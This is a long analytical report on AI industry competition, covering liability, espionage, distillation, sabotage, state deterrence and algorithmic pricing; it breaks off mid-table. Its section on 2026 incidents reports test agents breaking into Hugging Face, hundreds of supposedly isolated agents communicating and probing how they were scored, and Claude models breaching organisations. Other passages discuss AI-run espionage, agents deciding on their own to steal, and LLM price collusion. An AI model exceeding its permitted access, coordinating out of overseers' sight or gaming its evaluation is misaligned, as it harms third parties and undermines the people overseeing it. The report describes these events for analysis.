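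With two firms, liability at this level makes the right choice more profitable for the pair, but it does not stop either one from trying to be first. In the example with identical technology, liability would have to rise from 100 to about 131 before each firm preferred to wait whatever its rival did. Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, and giving academics more computing power and data to develop different kinds of AI. If these measures are not enough, they favour direct regulation.

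In Tsoy's model, holding the developer liable instead of its business customers does not affect safety, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding liability usually increases spending on safety, but it can reduce that spending if much of the harm is unavoidable, since everyone then earns less from using AI and has less reason to invest in it.

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a firm worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion. Liability therefore does least to deter firms from risking the largest disasters.

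### Airlines and banks

Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety, and crashes are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

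The main estimate is only borderline significant, but the link between profits and safety is stronger when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that good management explains both. The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. In data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, a margin one percentage point higher at a small airline went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher margins went with more reported incidents, though safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents.

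If competition reduces profits, it could make some airlines less safe. But Rose measured profitability rather than competition, and accident risk did not rise after the United States deregulated the airline industry in 1978. Federal inspectors continued to enforce safety rules, so the record does not show how safe airlines would have been under pressure from passengers alone.

A later study found a more complicated link between profit and safety. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU (Brigham Young University). For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One explanation is that managers cut corners when a small saving would let them reach the goal.

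Economists who study banks also disagree about competition. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that American banks took more risks once competition had reduced the profits they could expect from staying in business. Suppose a gamble gives a bank an even chance of gaining 60 or failing. If failure would cost it 100 in future profits, the gamble loses 20 on average. If competition has cut those future profits to 40, the same gamble gains 10. Customers have much less reason to object when deposit insurance returns their money either way.

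John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out in 2005 that competition also lowers the interest that borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added in 2010 that lower interest leaves a bank with less income from good loans to cover losses on bad ones. In their model, as more banks enter a concentrated market, a bank's risk of failure can first fall and then rise.

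Both industries suggest that a developer's finances affect how careful it is. A very profitable developer has more to lose from a scandal, while one with shrinking margins and huge bills for computing power might skip tests it would otherwise run.

### Customers who want leniency

Customers sometimes prefer the less careful firm. American states require emissions tests to limit air pollution, but a driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs. Many states let private garages do the testing, and a garage that passes a car that should fail may get years of repair work from the grateful owner.

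*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less than the one before. New garages were the most likely to be lenient when they faced competition.

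Cars might differ between more and less polluted areas, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. Mechanics can easily manipulate the tailpipe test for cars built before 1996, while newer cars have a computer that reports faults. Competition increased leniency significantly more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. This is good evidence that garages were competing by breaking the rules. However, the state restricts the price of a test, and garages might cheat less if they could attract customers with discounts.

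Credit ratings have a similar weakness, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. Ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market, according to a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn that Bennett and colleagues cite. Companies looking for a good rating had one more agency to try, while investors bore the losses from inaccurate ratings.

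### Which industry AI resembles

AI resembles different industries depending on the harm.

| Harm from AI | Who bears it | Can buyers tell which product is safer? | Closest industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes costly mistakes in a business's work | Mainly the buyer | Often, after using it | Airlines |
| A model helps a user commit fraud or break into computers | The user's victims | Yes, but some users want the less safe one | Emissions testing |
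| A paid auditor approves an unsafe model | People who rely on the audit | Rarely | Credit ratings |
| A misaligned system escapes | Potentially everyone | No | Bank failures, on a larger scale |

Market discipline should work best against everyday mistakes. A company whose coding agent deletes files can switch to another agent and will probably tell others. Tsoy's model fits this case well.

Competition should work worst as a check on misuse. A model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones too, and customers may leave for a model that refuses less, even if most of them mean no harm. Similarly, many of New York's drivers presumably had nothing against clean air and only wanted to avoid a repair bill.

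An escaped AI system endangers customers whichever developer they buy from, so switching to a more careful developer gives a customer almost no protection. Even a customer who fully understands the danger has little reason to pay more for the safer product. This case is the closest to the harm in the model by Choi and colleagues, except that their firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

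People who trust the market tend to expect small, visible failures before large ones. Customers and courts could then punish a careless developer while it can still pay, and the fear of losing future profits would make the others more careful. Those who doubt the market expect the first serious failure to be too large for this to work, or believe that customers will judge a model's safety by how helpful and polite it is. The airline record somewhat supports the first group, but airlines had decades of investigated crashes and strict safety rules to learn from. Most AI developers have neither, and the emissions tests show that competition can lead firms to break rules when customers benefit and enforcement is weak.

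## Industrial espionage and the spread of AI capability

Industrial espionage, in which a competitor or foreign government secretly takes a company's technical knowledge, can keep one firm from getting far ahead. It can also give a careful developer's technology to someone less careful.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the most valuable target because they hold the results of the computing power, data and research that went into training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI threats, cites security researchers who think a thief could sometimes use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost.

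Training methods include chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They take longer to become useful to a thief, who still has to build something with them. Outputs are easier to get, since a rival can ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. By 2023, leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Ways to get more out of the same computing power then spread mainly through employees who switched companies.

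| What the rival takes | What it still has to pay for | How soon it helps | What the owner can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | Almost at once | Possibly nothing, because the original stays in place |
| Training methods | Chips, data and its own training | Months or years | Who opened the files, but rarely what a rival did with them |
| Outputs | Access to the model and its own training | Weeks or months | The questions, but not always who sent them |
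| Staff knowledge | Salaries | From the first day, in part | The job change, but not what the person remembers |

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. They add that security varies between developers and may not stop a sophisticated attacker. The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that the defences work or that victims have not noticed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people acted out an AI race. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and the victims often found out too late to recover. Games are weak evidence of how often real theft happens, but these suggest that competitors under pressure think of stealing.

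### How theft changes the two dangers

Theft makes it harder for one developer to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists it as one reason a lead big enough to overpower everyone else may be less likely than supporters of racing claim. It concedes that AI might also help developers protect their systems much better against theft.

Distillation is a weaker check than weight theft because it works only on models that a rival can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports distillation attempts against the company's generally available models but none against Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. A leading developer that keeps its best model in-house therefore preserves the part of its lead that would matter most in a bid for power. Frequent copying also gives the developer a reason to release less.

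Theft and copying of AI models increase the danger from misuse and accidents. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. Its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. If so, a developer cannot prevent the spread just by refusing dangerous questions. The copying firm can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on how careful it is.

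Espionage could speed up or slow down AI development. Copying reduces the reward for research because the first firm to make a discovery profits from it for a shorter time. A smaller prize would make the firms in Gan's race model less hasty. With three firms, if copying cut the prize from half the value at stake to a quarter, the hurdle for a month of delay would fall from about 8.3% to 4.5%. Firms might also have less money for research, including safety research.

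Fear of theft can make a leading developer rush. Suppose a developer plans six months of safety tests but expects a careless rival to steal the weights after three. The developer may cut its tests short because it expects the rival to use the system before they are finished anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses a fictional scenario in which the weights of a system called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power and set off a sprint to copy and enlarge it.

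Spying could even help rivals hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, when the danger is moderate, two firms hold back only if each would soon notice the other speeding up, and a spy could supply that information. But a spy who can learn how far a rival has progressed may also be able to steal its methods.

### East German spying on West German industry

The best evidence that espionage closes gaps between competitors comes from the Cold War. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a network of informants in West German companies and universities. Most of the informants were mid-ranking engineers and scientists rather than heads of department. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured the effect of their reports on the East German economy.

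A Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, with keywords for each. Two economists used the keywords to match the information to industries. They then checked whether East Germany caught up with West Germany's total factor productivity faster in the industries its spies had reported on most. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The economists accounted for each country's own research and the initial productivity gap.

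When an East German industry received one standard deviation more information from spying, its productivity gap with West Germany shrank by an extra 7.3 percentage points, according to a summary by ITIF (2022), an American think tank. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry at 40% of the West German level would have been at about 35%.

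To test whether spies had simply concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the economists counted only information from informants who were already active at the start. In another test, they used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave slightly larger effects in the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017). The spying also had no apparent effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

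The overall size of the effect is less certain. The working paper's estimate, 6.3 percentage points on an average gap of 189%, is much smaller than the published one. Electronics gained far more, with a gap of 416% in 1989 that would have been 562% without espionage.

Most of the benefit of East Germany's spying came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and the industries closest to the West German level gained most. AI developers are close to one another technically, so a single theft of high-quality information might help a developer that is behind a lot. But spying displaced some of East Germany's own research, and a firm that relies on copying may likewise lose some of its ability to overtake the firm it copies.

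East Germany may also have been unusually good at using what it stole. The Soviet Union often had trouble fitting stolen technology into its industry, and many of its acquisitions led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

The study is less helpful on how theft affects the victim. West German productivity did not suffer, but the two countries' industries hardly competed for customers. AI developers do compete for customers, so the victim of a theft could lose sales as well as its lead.

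### What courts have established

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that join them into supercomputers, according to The Indian Express's *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The material covered the hardware and software used to train models, not model weights.

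Ding began copying files in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. While still at Google, he founded a Chinese company that proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft counts stand. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*.

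Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The remaining convictions establish that he stole the secrets, but not that he stole them for a government or that any company built a better system with them.

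Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former employee in August 2025 and another American developer, OpenAI, a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. A judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and, after xAI amended its complaint, dismissed it for good in June.

A judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to take secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). The judge also found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The ruling leaves open whether any employee took anything. Even with good evidence that an employee stole secrets, a company may be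 unable to show that the new employer was involved.

### Accusations of distillation

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

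Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If this is right, rivals start to erode a developer's lead within a day of a model's release.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. That was over nine times the February total for three companies. Copying may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

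At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Such heavy use is easy to notice, but when Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the charge on 8 September and extended it to StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says it makes development much faster and cheaper. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the agencies may mean later versions of those two.

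China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a common practice, and said that American developers have used it on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). This general defense of distillation does not settle whether the companies used fraudulent accounts.

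None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions in September.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that the copying strengthens the case for them, since large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. But export limits may also increase the motive to copy. East Germany came to rely more on spying as the West tightened its trade embargo.

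Large-scale copying probably took place, since several American developers and the US government describe the same pattern. Its effect is harder to judge because the accused companies also do their own research and Chinese models still trail American ones. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says firms that distil American models "can never get ahead of us", according to AP. That would be true of a firm that only copies, but a firm could combine what it copies with its own discoveries.

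### When AI agents do the spying

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company had seen the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European government bodies. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and emails from at least two makers of drone parts. It then spent several days working out how the vision system was built and found details of an unannounced product. AI did much of the work under human direction.

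These are Anthropic's own conclusions about people who used its models, and unlike the case against Ding, they have not been tested in court. The drone thefts also served a state rather than a rival AI company, but an AI-powered firm could use agents the same way against a competitor.

AI agents could make many more thefts worth attempting. Suppose a secret is worth $10 million to a rival and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, for an average gain of $1 million. If human specialists would cost $2 million, the rival has no financial reason to try. If agents cost $100,000, the rival would come out $900,000 ahead on average, before accounting for the risk of punishment. With a penalty of $20 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be more than 4.5% for the rival to expect a loss.

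For $2 million, the rival could make 20 attempts with agents. If the attempts were independent, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 4.5% chance of getting caught each time, it would also have about a 60% chance of getting caught at least once, so repeated spying is risky unless the spy is very hard to identify.

Stolen files are useful only if someone can find the important ones and understand them, and difficulty doing this held back the Soviet Union. Agents may also help with this, because they can sort and study large amounts of material quickly.

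Whether agents get caught less often depends partly on where they run. Anthropic says that investigators can no longer tell much about attackers from their skill, because one person with AI can now do what once took a team of specialists. But Anthropic could study these operations because the attackers used its models, which left it with records. A spy who ran an open-weight or stolen model on private computers would leave no such records with a developer, so one theft of weights could make later spying harder to trace.

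Responsibility would also be harder to prove. xAI could not connect OpenAI to the alleged acts of an employee, and a company whose agent stole a secret could claim that it never told the agent to steal. If the agent was misaligned, that might be true, because an agent told only to catch up with a competitor might decide by itself that stealing was the quickest way.

A firm that uses a rival's agents can also reveal secrets to that rival without any theft. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and the US agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for internal software work. In both cases, the work passed through the model of a competitor that was monitoring its use for signs of distillation.

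## Sabotage and deterrence between firms

A competitor that can get into a developer's systems to copy files can also damage them. Economists have studied sabotage since the 1980s in the theory of contests, where rivals compete for a prize and cannot recover what they spend. In their models, sabotage holds back the leader, but rivals use it less when there are more of them. Fear of sabotage might also deter a firm from trying to dominate the others. The best-known version of that idea is about governments, which can lawfully use force in ways that companies cannot.

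### Why rivals aim at the leader

Edward Lazear introduced sabotage to the economics of the workplace in 1989. If only one of several workers can win a promotion, each can improve her chances by working harder or by making a colleague's work worse. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the research that followed. One of its examples is the National Cash Register Company, whose owner in the 1890s paid salesmen to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

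Larger prizes lead to more sabotage. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more defenders and committed more fouls. To reduce sabotage, Lazear suggested narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the losers', although this also makes people work less hard. A windfall clause would similarly narrow the gap between winning and losing AI developers.

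Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, modeled a contest among three or more contestants who know each other's abilities. Each does best to attack the strongest rival, because a contestant has to beat everyone to win and will probably beat the weak rivals anyway. In the simplest version of the model, if abilities do not differ too much, these attacks cancel out the differences and everyone ends up with the same chance of winning.

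Among AI developers, sabotage of this kind would shrink the leader's advantage and make it harder for one firm to dominate. But rivals would target the strongest firm, which may not be the most dangerous, so a careful leader would attract more attacks than a reckless firm in fourth place. In Münster's model, the most able contestants may stay out of the contest because they expect so much sabotage. He also finds that rivals concentrate on easy victims, so a developer with poor security might suffer more than the leader.

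Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from sport, because saboteurs in other fields rarely leave records. Judo referees penalise moves that only hinder an opponent's attack. A 2009 rule change removed the penalty for the first such move, and fighters then used more of them. Amegashie (2013), in an overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, describes a study of 1,422 fights in which weaker fighters were more likely to use these moves and stronger ones more likely to face them.

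Close contests also produce more sabotage. Across 9,646 British horse races, jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in handicaps, where the better horses carry extra weight to even up the chances. Forethought's idea of keeping AI developers close together by making the leader sell older models' weights could also encourage sabotage. Rivals would have no reason to sabotage a developer that was too far ahead for sabotage to bring it back within reach, so sabotage is least effective as a check when one firm's lead is most dangerous.

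A leading firm can try to avoid sabotage by hiding how far ahead it is. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which players who were ahead before the last round attracted more sabotage, and players who expected this worked less hard in the early rounds. Keeping performance secret restored their early effort. A developer could likewise keep its best model in-house. But Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more willing to hold back when they can see each other's progress, so the visibility that helps slow a race may also help saboteurs choose a target.

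### How the number of rivals changes the gain

Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the leader's effort is 10 and its only rival's is 5, the rival has a 33% chance of winning. If the rival halves the leader's effort by sabotage, its chance rises to 50%.

With a second follower whose effort is also 5, each follower starts with a 25% chance. If one of them halves the leader's effort, its own chance rises only to 33%, and the other follower gains just as much without spending anything or taking any risk. The table compares sabotage with honest work that doubles the follower's own effort.

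| Firms in the contest | Follower's chance at first | After halving the leader's effort | After doubling its own effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and one follower | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Leader and two followers | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Leader and four followers | 17% | 20% | 29% |

Sabotage and honest work are equally effective when there is one follower, but honest work is more effective when there are more. Honest work improves a firm's position against every rival, while sabotage improves it only against the victim. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found this effect in a model of lobbying and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

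A field of five developers should therefore see less sabotage than a field of two. This favours having more rivals, whereas in race models each new firm usually adds danger. A large field is also less likely to bring down a leader by sabotage, because each follower would prefer another to take the risk, even if all of them would gain.

How much the number of followers matters depends on the cost of sabotage. If sabotage costs a firm 10% of the value of the prize, including the risk of punishment, it is worthwhile when there is one follower but not when there are two. If AI agents cut the cost to 2%, it is worthwhile even with four. Two followers could also share the cost, since together they gain 17 percentage points from halving the leader's effort.

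Experiments have barely tested how the number of competitors affects sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite one in which group size made no difference, but each act of sabotage in it hurt all the saboteur's opponents at once, so none of them benefited from harm done to another. An attack on a supplier that all of a firm's rivals depend on would likewise hurt them all. Since AI developers share a few suppliers of chips and computing power, having many developers may give less protection than the table suggests, at least from a firm that can manage without the supplier it attacks.

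### Retaliation and its limits

In laboratory contests, players who suffer sabotage tend to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters others from starting. For this to work, players have to meet more than once, and victims have to know who sabotaged them. Amegashie reports an experiment in which revealing saboteurs' identities reduced sabotage. However, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the damage can grow with each round if players can retaliate against retaliation.

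Nuclear deterrence rests on the same kind of threat with far larger stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. A state attacks only if it values the gain at more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 90%, the gain must exceed about 122. If π is only 10%, it must exceed 9,100. A state whose weapons can survive a first strike is therefore much safer from attack.

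The paper finds no equivalent in a race to AGI. A developer that has fallen behind or chosen to wait has no second strike to punish the one that goes ahead. Several writers have instead looked for a threat that takes effect before the leader finishes.

### A threat to disable dangerous projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that powerful states will disable a rival's AI project if it threatens their survival. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Other states would have a reason to intervene whether they expected the rival to control its superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. A state that expects others to disable its project may decide not to bid for dominance.

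*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats of sabotage that escalate from cyberattacks to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres. For deterrence to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and stop it.

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. A state that cares only about these figures will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 70%. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, object that the threat of sabotage adds little, because the victim loses a project it would also have lost by stopping voluntarily. In this example, sabotage leaves the state only 30 worse off than stopping would. If the other side could impose a further loss of 50, a 47% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the state, but larger penalties also make a war more likely.

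Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it refused all talks and inspections, other states would also learn more about its intentions.

### Three objections

Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, and no single moment turns a project into a threat. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work among many sites. Even a visible project is hard to assess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so both sides in a crisis may believe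 they would win. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also treats the difficulty of observing a rival's progress as a central weakness of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can agree on a line, and they propose the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They say most forecasts put that point months or years before superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can work, because nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

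The proposed line is sensible but hard to see from outside. OpenAI's research staff already use agents heavily, and an outsider could hardly tell when their work stopped needing people. A vague line is also riskier here than for cyberattacks, because a state that attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, while a developer may cross the line during ordinary research.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could tell who had attacked it, since AI might imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter because MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project, not of punishing an attack, and sabotage stops the project no matter who carries it out.

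If the victim of sabotage blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing. A saboteur that wants the victim to change course also has to communicate its conditions, which is difficult while it denies involvement.

Sabotage might escalate into the war it was supposed to prevent. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China would accept some risk of American dominance to avoid nuclear retaliation. If so, China's threat of sabotage would not be credible. They suggest that the United States could instead protect its projects and promise massive retaliation, though they call this risky too.

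Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They want states to discuss limits in advance, inspect each other's data centres and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Limiting protection would be hard to reconcile with keeping model weights safe from thieves, but it is important to the argument because, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, better defences could make covert sabotage impossible and leave only the threat of missiles.

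Other researchers would rather make states less vulnerable to losing the race, because a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance alongside resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and draws on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

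### What changes when the rivals are companies

The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is about states, and a company could not openly adopt it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter or damage other people's computers without permission, so a company that announced it would disable any rival's training run above a certain size would give prosecutors evidence against itself. The act has no exception for victims who strike back. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let companies enter an attacker's computers for limited purposes, but it did not pass.

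Secret sabotage is possible, but it is a poor deterrent because a developer that doesn't know somebody wanted it to slow down may repair its system and continue. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines AGIs destroying each other so quickly that people mistake the attacks for technical failures. The essay is speculative and assumes that the attacker can find every backup, which would be very difficult. If such attacks succeeded, they would remove a rival without giving anyone a reason for restraint.

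Companies also have more to lose from the law than states do. Courts can fine a firm and imprison its managers, and investors can sell its shares, which should deter most managers from ordering sabotage. But this deterrent protects reckless developers as much as careful ones, because a rival has no more right to disable a system it believes is dangerous than any other system. The rival can warn the public, sue or ask a government to intervene, but somebody else has to decide whether to stop the project.

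Sabotage across borders could involve governments anyway. If an American firm damaged a Chinese firm's models, China would have to work out whether the American government had approved the attack. The same objections about attribution and escalation would then apply, even if neither government had chosen the attack.

Resilience is easier for companies to adopt because they can keep backups and spare suppliers without threatening anyone. RAND has argued that a modest advantage in resilience could let firms that don't reach advanced AI first pull ahead later. A firm that believes this has less reason to sabotage a leader.

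### Trading companies with armies

Some companies have had the right to use force. In 1602, the Dutch parliament gave the new Dutch East India Company a monopoly on the country's trade with Asia, along with the power to build forts, keep soldiers and make war. Its main European competitor in the spice trade, the English East India Company, had been founded two years earlier and also sailed with armed ships.

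The two companies fought around Java and the spice islands in 1618 and 1619. Their governments, which were friendly at the time, then imposed a treaty that required the companies to share the trade and the cost of defending it. The companies still mistrusted each other. In 1623, Dutch officials on Ambon, an island in what is now Indonesia, tortured and beheaded ten of the English company's men, whom they accused of plotting to seize the fort.

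The English company was too weak in the region to retaliate. It gave up most of its trade in the spice islands and concentrated on India. It received compensation in 1654, after England fought a war with the Dutch Republic that also had other causes.

Rivalry between the Dutch and English East India companies did little to protect the people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. In 1621, the Dutch company conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. The English company had a post on one of the islands but did not prevent this.

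When the companies used force, the stronger one won and no stable balance emerged. Only governments could impose a treaty or obtain compensation. News of the treaty took months to reach Asia, and the English company waited 31 years for compensation. AI developers differ from these companies in many ways, most importantly because no government has given them the right to attack anyone, but delay matters for them too. Agents could seriously damage a rival in hours, while a court case would still take years.

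### Intrusions by developers' own agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

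An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. OpenAI said that month that its agents had probed US government websites, according to AP, though this does not mean they got in. Both developers paused some work after the incidents.

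These incidents show that agents can break into real organisations without anyone telling them to, and that a developer may not notice at once. Some of the break-ins happened during tests meant to measure this ability safely. There is no sign that a developer ordered its agents to attack a rival in any of these cases, so they are not evidence that AI companies sabotage each other.

This is a problem for deterrence, which works on people who are deciding whether to attack. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat of retaliation would not have prevented the attack, except perhaps by making the company more careful with its tests. If the victim had been a competing developer, it could easily have mistaken the attack for deliberate sabotage. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely cause until a week after the attack ended. A victim that retaliated before then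 would have been guessing who had attacked it and whether the attack was intentional.

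## How AI agents behave as market competitors

Customers can discipline a firm by switching to a rival only if the rival offers something better or cheaper. Firms are beginning to leave pricing decisions to AI agents. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. If the agents settle on high prices by themselves, the firms compete less than they appear to.

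### How two sellers keep prices high without talking

Suppose two shops sell similar drinks to 1,000 potential customers a day, and each drink costs the shop $1. Some people prefer one shop to the other, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. The example's prices follow a test market that many pricing experiments use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives that market's competitive price as about $1.47 and the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit as about $1.93.

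| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
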